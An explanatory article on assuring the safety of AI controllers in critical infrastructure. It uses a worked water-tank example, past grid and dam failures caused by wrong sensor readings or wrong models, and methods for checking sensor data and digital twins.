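# Safety assurance for AI that controls critical infrastructure: command limits, sensor integrity and digital twin validation

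## How does an AI system come to control physical infrastructure?

Power grids, water works, gas plants and air traffic systems run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment, as opposed to office IT such as email and billing. Automatic control in OT is much older than AI. Float switches, for example, have started and stopped pumps for generations, by rules that an engineer chose and could write on one page. An AI controller instead learns its rule when engineers fit it to past data or train it by trial and error in a simulation. Its output either sets a command to physical equipment or goes to a person as a proposed command. Inspecting the numbers inside a trained network reveals little about which command it will output next, so confidence in the controller has to rest largely on things outside it, such as the sensor readings it receives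 and the simulation in which engineers tested it.

### One turn of the control cycle

An invented water tank is simple enough to work through by hand. Its floor area is 500 m², its walls are vertical, and it overflows at 6.0 m. A pump fills it at up to 0.30 m³/s, and a town draws water out. The tank has one level sensor with a standard error of 0.02 m, so roughly two readings in three fall within 2 cm of the true level. One flow meter measures the water going in and another the water going out. An AI controller sets the pump every 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. To predict what a pump setting will do, the operators use one equation:

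new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time / area

Say that at 9:45 the level was 4.00 m, the pump was running at 0.20 m³/s and the town was drawing 0.10 m³/s. The equation predicts a rise of 0.10 × 900 / 500 = 0.18 m, to 4.18 m at 10:00.

At 10:00 the level sensor converts the water pressure at the tank floor into an electrical signal. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that sits near the equipment and repeats a short program many times a second. The PLC converts the signal into a reading of 4.21 m and sends it to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. This software gathers readings from many PLCs, displays them to operators and sends commands back to the PLCs.

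The reading and the prediction now differ by 0.03 m, a gap engineers call a residual. Neither number is exact, because the sensor's readings scatter and the prediction depends on two imperfect flow meters. State estimation combines the two numbers into the most likely level, say 4.20 m. This correction is small in a tank, but on a power grid the same step computes the condition of a whole network from many imperfect measurements, including at points with no instrument.

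The decision also depends on a model of how each action would change the level. If the town keeps drawing 0.10 m³/s, the level would fall to 4.02 m by 10:15 with the pump off and rise to 4.56 m with the pump at full power. Some controllers run such predictions live and pick the best option. Others are trained beforehand by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results) over thousands of days simulated with the model, and at 10:00 they map the current state directly to an action. In these controllers, an error in the model may become part of the learned rule, where no live prediction would reveal it.

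Suppose electricity is cheap this morning and the controller chooses 0.25 m³/s. That number is a setpoint, a target value that a local controller must hold. SCADA carries it to the PLC, which compares it with the inflow meter's reading and speeds up or slows down the pump motor until the two match. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The level sensor measures the rising water in the tank, and the cycle begins again at 10:15.

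In this arrangement, the AI controller works in a slow outer loop, sending setpoints to the PLC, which controls the motor in a fast inner loop. The PLC will hold even a bad setpoint for 15 minutes. With the pump at its maximum and no water leaving, the water level rises 0.54 m in that time.

### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers commonly sort these devices with the Purdue Model, which maps industrial networks in layers, from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The table's examples of AI use come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies.

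| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
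| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (the archive of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

Predictive models are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the operator has exported from the plant. The tank's AI controller would run at level 2 or 3 and send its setpoint down to the PLC at level 1.

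A system's level is a poor guide to its power over the equipment. Two models can run on the same level 2 server and read the same data, but if one displays its output on a screen and the other sends commands to a pump, their errors will have very different consequences.

### Advice, approval and closed-loop control

An AI system can have one of three degrees of authority. If it only advises, it gives the tank's operators a forecast, such as that the level will reach 5.8 m by evening, and they decide what to do. If it needs approval, it proposes a specific command, such as a pump flow of 0.25 m³/s, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. Under closed-loop control, it sends the command to the pump without a person approving it.

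The Texas grid operator uses AI for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools, one for the charge left in the state's grid batteries and one for large flexible loads, meaning big customers that can vary their demand. Both update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead, using five-minute steps for the first two hours. The main forecast averages the results of seven machine-learning models. Staff use the tools to spot and analyze problems, and neither tool issues commands. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant called Genie to advise on planned and unplanned outages. According to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), Genie reads free-form outage reports, matches them with SCADA and weather data, and summarizes the likely effect for operators,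 who still make the scheduling decision.

Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents had direct, closed-loop control of acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This stage uses a solvent called amine to strip hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability, then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in force. The rollout took three phases, each giving the agents control of more of the process. Early results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions by operators.

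These efficiency figures come from the vendor, Yokogawa, which released them while detailed evaluation was still under way. In its announcement, Yokogawa did not report how often the existing safety functions had to override the agents, which would be better evidence of whether the agents should have their current authority.

Some cases are hard to classify. Stewart and colleagues present Entergy Louisiana, a utility, as a success for closed-loop optimization, with 536 outages reportedly prevented by automatically rerouting power. Yet they also describe the system as predicting which transformers are close to failing so that the company can replace them, which requires a human crew. One product may well do both, so it makes sense to judge authority for each command separately, by asking who or what can open a given switch and whether anyone has to agree first.

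Human approval suits many of the cases in between. CISA suggests that plants put recommendations from more passive AI systems through their existing change-management process, so that an engineer signs off on an AI proposal as on any other change.

### How far has it gone?

Surveys suggest that infrastructure operators use AI much more for planning and asset management than for minute-to-minute operation. In an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey of grid operators, cited in *AI for the Grid* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 70% used AI for asset management and planning, 54% for grid development, and 23% in daily operations such as load forecasting. A load forecast is advice, so the share using AI in closed-loop control must be smaller than 23%, perhaps much smaller. The operators were skeptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software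 that advises. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the IEA has also called deployment in the energy industry slow and fragmented, partly because of scarce digital skills, scattered data and cybersecurity worries.

The consultancy Deloitte found utilities further along, with deployments outnumbering pilots in 19 of the 20 uses it surveyed. Depending on the task, 35% to 52% of respondents had deployed AI for infrastructure maintenance, and 32% to 37% for planning and design. Planning leads the IEA's list but trails in Deloitte's, though the two results are not directly comparable because the IEA grouped planning with asset management. Both surveys classify AI by task, which does not show how much authority it has. "Outage management", for example, can mean giving a dispatcher a ranked list or issuing a switching order automatically.

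For some time, AI has mainly been used to advise operators. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries in 2022 and 2023. The five use cases it chose all fit into a human operator's ordinary workflow: renewable energy forecasting, security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management.

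AI systems are gaining more authority over infrastructure. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment, that AI adoption in American infrastructure is already moving faster than the safeguards. They expect AI gradually to displace human labor, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. If they are right, low use in daily operations today is little reassurance, because a small change in software permissions can turn a forecasting tool into a controller.

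### What makes a simulation a digital twin

Fadhili's agents learned in a simulator, and the tank's controller relies on an equation. Vendors often call such models digital twins, though experts told a committee of the US National Academies that the term has no agreed definition. The committee's report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behavior of a particular system, is updated with data from that system, can make predictions, and informs decisions that have value. The definition centers on a two-way exchange in which data from the physical system correct the model and the model's results lead to changes in the system, either automatically or through a person who acts on them.

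An ordinary simulation lacks that exchange. Suppose an engineer had run the level equation over a typical week of demand before the tank was built, to check that 6.0 m was tall enough. That would have been a useful simulation. The same equation becomes a digital twin when a new reading corrects its starting level every 15 minutes and its prediction helps to choose the pump setting. The tank's twin does not need to be elaborate, because the committee counts simplified models as well as detailed replicas, provided that the model suits the decision.

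By this test, Fadhili's simulator is a twin only if plant data keep updating it and its output still informs the plant's operation. A simulator that engineers used once for training and then stopped using would not qualify as a twin, however realistic it was.

The two-way exchange makes a twin valuable, but it also lets errors affect the physical equipment. A mistake in the design study would have stayed in a report until someone reviewed it, whereas a mistake in the twin reaches the pump within minutes. The pump then changes the level, which returns to the twin as new data. The twin can also receive bad data from the equipment. ERCOT has found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data to the program that dispatches generators, and that some such problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The National Academies committee adds that coupling models,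 data and physical equipment may produce new instabilities that none of the parts would show alone.

### Safety and security

In this field, "safe" and "secure" mean different things. Safety, formally called functional safety, concerns physical harm. Operational technology (OT) controls equipment that can injure people or damage property, and it has to work in a way that prevents this. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it.

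Safety can fail without security failing, and vice versa. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 4.0 m and the pump floods the road, safety has failed without an attacker. An intruder who copies a year of flow data breaches security without causing a flood. An intruder who subtracts a meter from every level reading causes both failures at once, and the controller receives readings much like those from a faulty sensor.

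The remedies differ too. Encryption can stop someone from altering a reading on its way from the PLC to SCADA, but it cannot correct a wrong reading from a dirty sensor. A simple safety instrumented system, such as a separate high-level switch that cuts power to the pump, works whether the cause is dirt, a software bug or an intruder, as long as the intruder cannot also reach the switch.

### Before anyone trusts the command

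If the tank's sensor reads 5.50 m, the town is drawing 0.10 m³/s and the AI controller orders the full 0.30 m³/s, the equation predicts a level of 5.86 m after 15 minutes, which is high but harmless. But if the sensor is reading 0.20 m too low, the predicted level is 6.06 m and the tank overflows. The tank also overflows if the sensor is right but the town stops drawing water just after the decision, because the predicted level is then 6.04 m. The controller receives the same inputs in all three cases, so it gives the same order.

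An operator with a single level sensor needs some way to find out that a reading of 5.50 m is wrong. The operator also needs evidence that the equation describes this tank, and the equation may no longer do so after a contractor connects a pipe that bypasses the outlet meter. A controller that has kept the level within bounds for a thousand simulated days may not do the same with the real pump and the real town. An engineer's test run might send its command to the live PLC by mistake. Someone or something has to decide whether an order for 0.30 m³/s may reach the pump when the tank is nearly full, and 12 to 14 minutes may not be enough for a person to notice and act. A regulator who was not there for any of the training needs to decide what to accept as proof that the system is safe.

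## What has happened when control rested on wrong readings or wrong models?

Official investigations have reconstructed several accidents in which operators or automatic controls acted on wrong information about their equipment. None of the accidents below involved AI. People and ordinary programmed logic gave the commands, and the logic was simple enough for investigators to work out what each wrong input had done.

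### Taum Sauk: a reservoir with loose sensors

A reservoir at the Taum Sauk plant in Missouri overflowed because its sensors read low, much as a tank can. The plant, owned by the utility AmerenUE, stored energy by pumping water up to the mountaintop reservoir at night and releasing it through turbines by day. A rockfill dike topped by a 10-foot (3 m) concrete wall surrounded the 55-acre (22-hectare) reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway, so operators could prevent overfilling only by stopping the pumps in time. They ran the pumps remotely from another plant, and nobody was on site at night, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

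In the fall of 2004, AmerenUE lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced its level instruments. The new instruments were three pressure sensors hung in plastic pipes deep in the water, and the control system converted their readings into a water level. The conversion is correct only if the sensors stay at a known height. If a sensor rises by a foot, it has a foot less water above it, and the displayed level is a foot too low. To avoid piercing the new liner with bolts, the installers tied the pipes to steel cables instead of anchoring them to the concrete. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, judged this mounting inferior to every earlier level system at the plant. The three engineers served as an independent panel for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dam.

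As a backup, two probes near the top of the wall completed an electrical circuit when water touched them. At first, either probe could stop the pumps. After some false trips, a contractor added a 60-second delay and later changed the program so that both probes had to be wet. Someone also raised the probes, but the investigating panel never learned when or why. The upper probe was then higher than 33 of the wall's panels, so water had to rise about 8 inches (20 cm) above the lowest panel to reach it.

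The first clear warning came on September 25, 2005, when winds from the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. Two days later, employees climbed onto their vehicle and saw the water 4 inches below the top of the wall, while the instruments showed the normal level, about a foot below the wall's lowest point. One of the three sensors differed from the other two by a foot. The staff dropped that sensor from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result.

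In early October an inspection showed that the pipes had broken free of their fasteners and bowed sideways. The staff understood that this made the water level read lower than it was, and they lowered the automatic shutoff by 2 feet. They had all the repair materials by November 23 but had trouble booking a diver, and the repair was delayed toward spring. In the meantime, operators checked the level by eye once a week. Money may have been a factor, since the Southeast Missourian reported that every foot of water meant profitable generation and that the plant's superintendent felt pressure from his bosses after lowering the level.

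The pipes kept moving. At 5:50 a.m. on December 13, a separate pressure gauge at the power plant indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. At 11:20 that night, the displayed level fell 1.5 feet in a minute while both pumps were running. At 4:39 a.m. on December 14, one pump stopped automatically. At 5:15, the remote operator manually stopped the other at a displayed elevation of 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic limit of 1,594. The true elevation was about 1,597.7 feet, and water was already pouring over the wall. The backup probes had not stopped either pump or raised an alarm.

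The dike gave way at about the same time, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) gives a peak flow of about 273,000 cubic feet (7,700 m³) per second. Courthouse News reported that the flood washed away a state park superintendent's home and injured the family of five, but killed no one.

Comparing pump flow with water level would have exposed the fault days earlier. Each pump could move up to 3,000 cubic feet of water per second, and the reservoir's surface was about 2.4 million square feet. By the same equation as for the tank, running both pumps for 20 minutes should raise the level by 6,000 × 1,200 / 2,400,000 = 3.0 feet. On December 11, the displayed level rose 0.17 feet in 20 minutes with both pumps running. On the night of December 13, it rose a little over 1 foot in 20 minutes. The control system recorded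 the rate of rise, but nobody had programmed an alarm for implausible rates.

FERC's staff and the panel disagreed about the backup. The staff estimated that the water reached the lower probe, so the original either-probe rule, with a 10-second delay, would have stopped the pump and kept the last 3.6 inches of water from going over. The panel concluded that both probes were too high. Even by the staff's estimate, the water would already have been almost 5 inches above the lowest wall panel when it reached the lower probe, so the original rule would only have reduced an overflow that correctly placed probes could have prevented.

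AmerenUE also had no formal process for reviewing or testing changes to the control program. In one change, a programmer left two letters out of a variable name, which cut one pump off from the probes altogether. The mistake did no harm on December 14 only because that pump had already stopped.

### Ohio, 2003: two control rooms with an outdated picture

State estimation on a power grid depends on knowing which lines are in service as well as what the meters read. On August 14, 2003, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability across several states, had the wrong status for two lines. At the same time, the alarms failed at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio. The blackout that began shortly after 4 p.m. affected an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and cut off 61,800 MW of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power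 System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructed the afternoon:

| Time (p.m.) | At MISO | At FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | State estimator gives a poor solution because its model includes a line that is out of service | |
| 1:00 | Analyst corrects the line's status and gets a good solution, but forgets to turn the automatic schedule back on | |
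| 1:31 | | A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 2:02 | A line in southern Ohio hits a tree and trips, but stays in service in the estimator's model | |
| 2:14 | | Alarm software stalls |
| 2:40 | Staff find the schedule off and turn it on, but the estimator cannot reach a solution | |
| 2:54 | | Backup alarm server fails, 13 minutes after the primary |
| 3:05 | | First major line hits a tree and trips, at 44% of its rating |
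| 3:32 | | Second major line hits a tree and trips, at 88% |
| 3:41 | Estimator works again after staff correct the second line's status | Third major line hits a tree and trips, at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 4:06 | | A fourth major line trips, and the failures spread out of control |

MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes and used the result for contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one line or generator after another to see whether the remaining equipment would overload. The estimator still had the tripped line in service, which did not match the measured flows, so it could not find a consistent solution. An engineer suspected the right line at 3:09, but an operator wrongly said it was in service. Twenty minutes passed before anyone telephoned the neighboring grid operator to check.

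FirstEnergy's failure gave fewer signs. Its alarm program stalled while processing one event, and incoming data piled up behind it. When the primary server failed, the program moved to the backup server still stalled, and the backup failed too. The chart recorders kept running but drew flat lines at the last valid values, and nobody in the control room remarked on it. Computer support staff restarted the primary server at 3:08, and their diagnostics showed every program running. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check with the operators.

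With no alarms, the operators assumed the grid was healthy. When a neighboring utility called at 2:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, they had no record of the trip, and they later dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. Their system had no alarm to warn them that the alarms had failed. The Task Force's interim account, *How and Why the Blackout Began*, found that FirstEnergy lacked procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working and to test those tools after a repair.

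Overgrown trees, not bad data, caused the three line failures between 3:05 and 3:41. After the first failure, the grid could no longer lose certain other equipment without dangerous overloads, and a working contingency analysis would have shown this. By about 3:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might have been too late. Because of the bad data, the operators lost about 40 minutes in which they could have acted, though nobody can know whether they would have made good decisions.

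### The western grid, 1996: a simulation that stayed calm

On August 10, 1996, the western North American grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. When engineers entered the day's events into the planners' detailed simulation of the grid, the simulated grid stayed stable. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes what the simulation had left out.

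Power flows from the Northwest to California were heavy that afternoon. At 3:42:37 p.m., a 500 kV line near Portland sagged close to a tree and short-circuited, and its 1,300 MW shifted onto other lines. Voltages along the lower Columbia River stayed low for five minutes. Two smaller lines then failed, and at 3:47:37 the thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to shut down because their protective equipment malfunctioned. Power on the lines to California began swinging up and down about once every four seconds. At 3:48:52, 75 seconds after the McNary generators began to shut down, those lines disconnected and the failures cascaded.

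Swings like these occur because groups of generators hundreds of miles apart speed up and slow down against each other, somewhat like weights on a spring. The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly a swing dies out. For small values, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before. At a damping ratio of 10%, the swings shrink by almost half each time. At zero they continue indefinitely, and below zero they grow. The recordings from 1996 showed damping near zero at first, then −2.66%, and finally −7.62%, at which each swing is about 60% larger than the one before.

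The simulated swings, by contrast, died away. The simulated voltages did not sag as the real ones had, and the dip in frequency was only 60% as deep as the recorded one. The standard model combined data that individual utilities had supplied, and Kosterev and colleagues had to change five parts of it:

- **The direct-current line to Los Angeles.** The model held its power constant, but the real line's controls ran into their limits and began to swing with the rest of the grid.
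- **Automatic generation control.** Central software raised output at three large dams after the McNary generators failed, which put more strain on the lines. The model left this out.
- **Large steam turbines.** The model assumed that they would quickly raise their output when frequency fell, but many cannot do so for minutes.
- **Voltage controls on the lower Columbia.** Several plants had controls or limits that reduced their voltage support in the minutes before the collapse.
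- **Customer demand.** The model used a simple formula for demand that did not represent the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps on a hot Saturday.

After these changes, the simulation gave a final damping of −6.35%, close to the recorded −7.62%. However, the engineers had adjusted the demand model to fit this one event after seeing that the simulated grid was still too stable, so only other events could show whether the model would predict well. Utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis.

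Before 1996, hardly anyone had measured how the whole western grid swings. The retrospective *Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026) notes that the grid then had no synchronized wide-area monitoring. Engineers knew of two north–south swing patterns and mostly believed that the slower one was more widespread and troublesome, but in fact the faster one was.

A similar gap had already caused problems in an earlier control experiment on the same grid. In 1978, engineers installed a device that varied the power on the direct-current line to damp a north–south swing. It made another swing, involving British Columbia, less stable, and they eventually switched it off. The engineers had designed the device for the one pattern they knew about, and they had no wide-area measurements with which to detect the other.

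### Solar plants that switched themselves off

Models can also become wrong when new kinds of equipment join the grid. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, undamaged solar plants cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, traced about 700 MW of the loss to a wrong reading inside the plants' inverters, the electronics that convert direct current from the panels into alternating current. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, which led the inverters to calculate a dangerously low frequency and disconnect. The grid's actual frequency had barely changed. Most of the other solar plants involved were set to stop producing power whenever the voltage dropped too far. Planners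 had expected solar plants to keep running through such a disturbance.

Similar losses followed near Odessa, Texas, where solar plants cut their output by more than 1,100 MW after a fault in May 2021 and by more than 1,700 MW after another in June 2022. NERC again found that the models used in grid studies had not predicted how the plants would respond. By then, the industry had known about the problem for five years. Plant owners could correct the setting that caused the Blue Cut losses, but the models still left out other protective functions, and those functions caused some of the later losses.

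### Rules for checking grid models

After 1996, western grid authorities required power plants to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate their models, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Repeating the tests matters because, as Allen and Kosterev warned in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (2013), new generators and new kinds of demand make models "drift" from the real system. They also warned that many individually insignificant errors can add up to a significant one.

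Tests of individual power plants would not have uncovered everything that was missing in 1996, because some of it, such as customer demand and the direct-current line's controls, lay outside the plants. BPA therefore also tests the grid as a whole. For more than two decades, it has routinely sent small power variations through the direct-current line and briefly switched on a large braking resistor at the Chief Joseph dam, then measured how the western grid swings. Trudnowski counts these tests among the main improvements since the outage, along with synchronized monitoring and NERC's modeling standard MOD-026-02.

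FERC's Order 901, issued in October 2023, is the main US rule for solar plants, wind farms and batteries. It directed NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance during disturbances. NERC had to submit them in three batches, one each November from 2024 to 2026, with model validation in the second. FERC wanted all of them in force before 2030. On that schedule, some plants might not be subject to every rule until more than 13 years after Blue Cut.

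### What changes if the controller is AI

Like the tank's controller, an AI controller at Taum Sauk would probably have kept pumping on a false level, unless its designers had also given it the pump flow and a reason to doubt the reading. If its reward had counted stored energy, it would have had AmerenUE's incentive to fill the reservoir to the brim. Training on the plant's archive might have made things worse, because the records from late 2005 include periods when both pumps ran and the displayed level barely rose, and the model could have learned to treat that pattern as normal.

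In Ohio, FirstEnergy's control system generally kept collecting valid data after its alarms failed, but no person could scan thousands of values by hand. A program with direct access to that data could have detected the first line trip within seconds. However, FirstEnergy's operators received some of the best evidence by telephone from neighboring utilities, grid operators and a nuclear plant. They misjudged much of it, but a controller connected only to SCADA would not have received it.

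The 1996 outage is the most worrying precedent for controllers that learn in simulation. An AI controller trained on the standard western model could have pushed heavy flows toward California thousands of times without the simulated grid ever breaking apart. More training would not have helped, because the model did not reproduce the dangerous behavior. The engineers of 1996 relied on the same model, but they could recognize from a recording afterward that the simulation was wrong. A trained controller cannot do this unless someone builds in a comparison between predictions and measurements.

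Other parts of these accidents have little to do with the type of controller. With an AI controller, AmerenUE would still have put off its repair, and the trees in Ohio would still have needed trimming. The accidents also can't be used to estimate how often wrong inputs lead to disaster, because investigators rarely write reports about bad readings that did no harm. They provide no evidence about an AI controller that gives a bad command in response to correct readings.

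### Five ways to lose the true picture

The table sorts these failures by type. An intruder can imitate the first three by falsifying readings, and test data mistaken for live data can have much the same effect.

| Failure mode | Example | Why it went unnoticed | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or displaced sensor | Taum Sauk's sensors rose with their loose pipes, and the level read about 4 feet low | All three sensors had the same weak mounting, and the backup probes were too high | Compare the rise in level with pump flow, and test the backup at a safe height |
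| Stale data | MISO's model kept a tripped line in service | Nobody had linked the line's status to the model | Update line status automatically, and confirm it with the neighboring operator when the estimator fails |
| Silent loss of monitoring | FirstEnergy's alarms stopped at 2:14 p.m. | Operators took the lack of alarms as good news | Add an independent alarm for the alarm system, and test it with operators after each repair |
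| Wrong model parameter | The 1996 model had large steam turbines responding too quickly to a drop in frequency | Utilities had supplied the data without enough testing | Test each plant, and repeat the test on a schedule |
| Missing behavior | The 1996 model left out automatic generation control, and later models left out the ways solar inverters disconnect | The simulations ran normally and gave plausible results | Compare simulations with recorded disturbances, including some that engineers did not use to adjust the model |

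## How can operators tell whether sensor readings are right?

Operators cannot tell from a reading alone whether it is right, so they have to compare it with something else, such as the limits of the equipment, the clock, another sensor or a law of physics. The useful comparison depends on the fault. The table lists common faults as they would appear in the tank.

| Fault | What the tank's operators see | What exposes it |
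|---|---|---|
| Dead signal | A cut wire sends no current | Range limit |
| Spike | The level jumps from 4.2 m to 5.9 m and back | Rate limit |
| Stale reading | The screen shows the level from 20 minutes ago | Time stamp |
| Excess noise | Readings scatter by 10 cm instead of 2 cm | Spread of recent readings |
| Stuck sensor | The level stays at 4.20 m while the tank fills | Comparison with the flow meters |
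| Offset | Every reading is 0.20 m too low | A second level sensor |
| Drift | Readings fall another 1 mm below the truth each hour | A second sensor of another type, or a person with a measuring tape |

Sensor drift can become large without any single reading looking odd. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a small working plant that purifies about five gallons (19 liters) of water a minute, and researchers often test detectors on its recordings. Between two of these recordings, readings from some of its chemical sensors shifted by up to 18 times their normal spread. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to depleted reagents and dirty probes, not tampering.

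### Limits and time stamps

The simplest checks test only whether a reading is possible. Many industrial sensors send a current of 4 milliamps for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top. A current of 0 milliamps therefore indicates a fault, such as a cut wire, rather than a low water level.

A rate limit catches impossible changes in a reading. With the pump at full power and nobody drawing water, the tank's level rises 3.6 cm a minute. Each reading also has a standard error of 2 cm, so the difference between two readings has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 cm, and three times that is 8.5 cm. Adding this to the 3.6 cm rise gives a sensible limit of about 12 cm on upward jumps between readings a minute apart. A limit on downward jumps would have caught the sudden drop in Taum Sauk's displayed level hours before the dike failed.

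Too little change can also be suspicious. If readings normally scatter by 2 cm, a value that stays the same to the millimeter for ten minutes suggests a frozen signal. However, some SCADA systems save bandwidth by sending a value only after it has changed by a set amount, so a healthy sensor can also produce a flat line. Variation doesn't rule out a fault either, since a sensor with a blocked pressure port may still show electronic jitter around an old level.

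An accurate reading still misleads if it is old. At full pump power, a reading that arrives five minutes late misses an 18 cm rise. Time stamps reveal the delay only if the device that takes the reading also stamps it. If SCADA stamps values on arrival, a PLC that keeps resending its last value looks up to date. One remedy is to have the PLC program add one to a counter in every cycle. If the counter stops, operators know that the program has stopped.

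Some power grid instruments measure phase angle, which is how far the alternating voltage has moved through its cycle at a given instant, so they need accurate clocks. At 60 cycles a second, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees, enough to make a healthy line look badly overloaded.

SCADA systems can attach a quality flag, such as "good" or "bad", to each value. An AI controller trained only on the values will ignore the flag unless its designers include it as an input or program a fallback for values flagged as bad.

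A reading of 5.50 m would pass all of these checks even if the true level were 5.70 m. Operators need a second source of information about the level to detect the error.

### Redundant sensors and voting

If two level sensors disagree by more than 8.5 cm, one of them is probably wrong, but operators can't tell which from those two readings alone. With three sensors, the controller can use the middle value, so a single bad sensor does little harm however far off it is.

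Voting matters most for automatic shutoffs, where designers must balance missed emergencies against needless stops. Suppose each high-level switch on the tank has a 1% chance of failing to respond to high water and a 1% chance of tripping when the level is normal.

| Rule for stopping the pump | Chance of missing high water | Chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two switches | 0.01% | 2% |
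| Both of two switches | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three switches | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If a plant requires both switches to activate before a trip, instead of either one, it makes a missed trip about 200 times as likely. AmerenUE made this change to avoid false trips. Adding a third switch keeps the risks of false and missed trips low.

These figures assume that the switches fail independently, which they rarely do. If one failure in 20 disables all three switches at once, perhaps through a shared power supply or mounting, such failures alone cause a miss 0.05% of the time, compared with 0.03% for independent failures. Adding a fourth identical switch would barely help. It would be better to combine different kinds of instruments, such as a radar sensor above the water and a pressure sensor below it, with separate mountings and wiring. Foam may distort the radar reading and sludge may block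 the pressure port, but one cause is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

### Comparing readings with physics

A tank with a single level sensor still has some redundancy, because the flow meters can also be used to estimate changes in its level. Suppose the inflow is 0.10 m³/s, the outflow is 0.08 m³/s, and the level reading stays the same for an hour. If the tank has a surface area of 500 m², the level should have risen by 0.02 × 3,600 / 500 = 0.144 m.

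Whether that mismatch is large depends on the errors in all the instruments. Say that each flow meter has an error of about 0.002 m³/s that stays constant over the hour. After *t* seconds, the mismatch has a standard deviation of

√[2 × 0.02² + 2 × (0.002 × *t* / 500)²]

The first term comes from the level readings at the start and end, and the second comes from the two flow meters, whose errors build up over time.

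| Time since the sensor stuck | Missing rise | Standard deviation | Mismatch in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.036 m | 0.029 m | 1.3 |
| 30 minutes | 0.072 m | 0.030 m | 2.4 |
| 45 minutes | 0.108 m | 0.032 m | 3.4 |
| 60 minutes | 0.144 m | 0.035 m | 4.1 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the check catches the fault after about 39 minutes. A threshold of 2 would catch it after 25 minutes, but with 96 checks a day it would give about four false alarms a day instead of one every four days.

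The level rises only about 9 cm before the alarm sounds, which makes the delay less worrying. With the pump at full power and no outflow, the alarm would sound in under two and a half minutes, after about the same rise. Operators can allow for this by keeping the normal maximum level well over 9 cm below the rim, with extra room for the time they take to respond. But if inflow and outflow differ by less than about 0.0085 m³/s, the alarm may never sound, because the flow meters' own errors could explain the mismatch.

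The operators also have to run the prediction forward from the start of the hour. If they reset it to the sensor's reading every 15 minutes, as happens when a digital twin is corrected by the sensor it is meant to check, each mismatch is only 1.3 standard deviations.

An alarm does not identify its cause, because a stuck level sensor, a bad flow meter and a hidden leak of 0.02 m³/s can all produce the same numbers. If the cause is a leak, the sensor is right, and the equation is wrong because it does not account for the leaking water.

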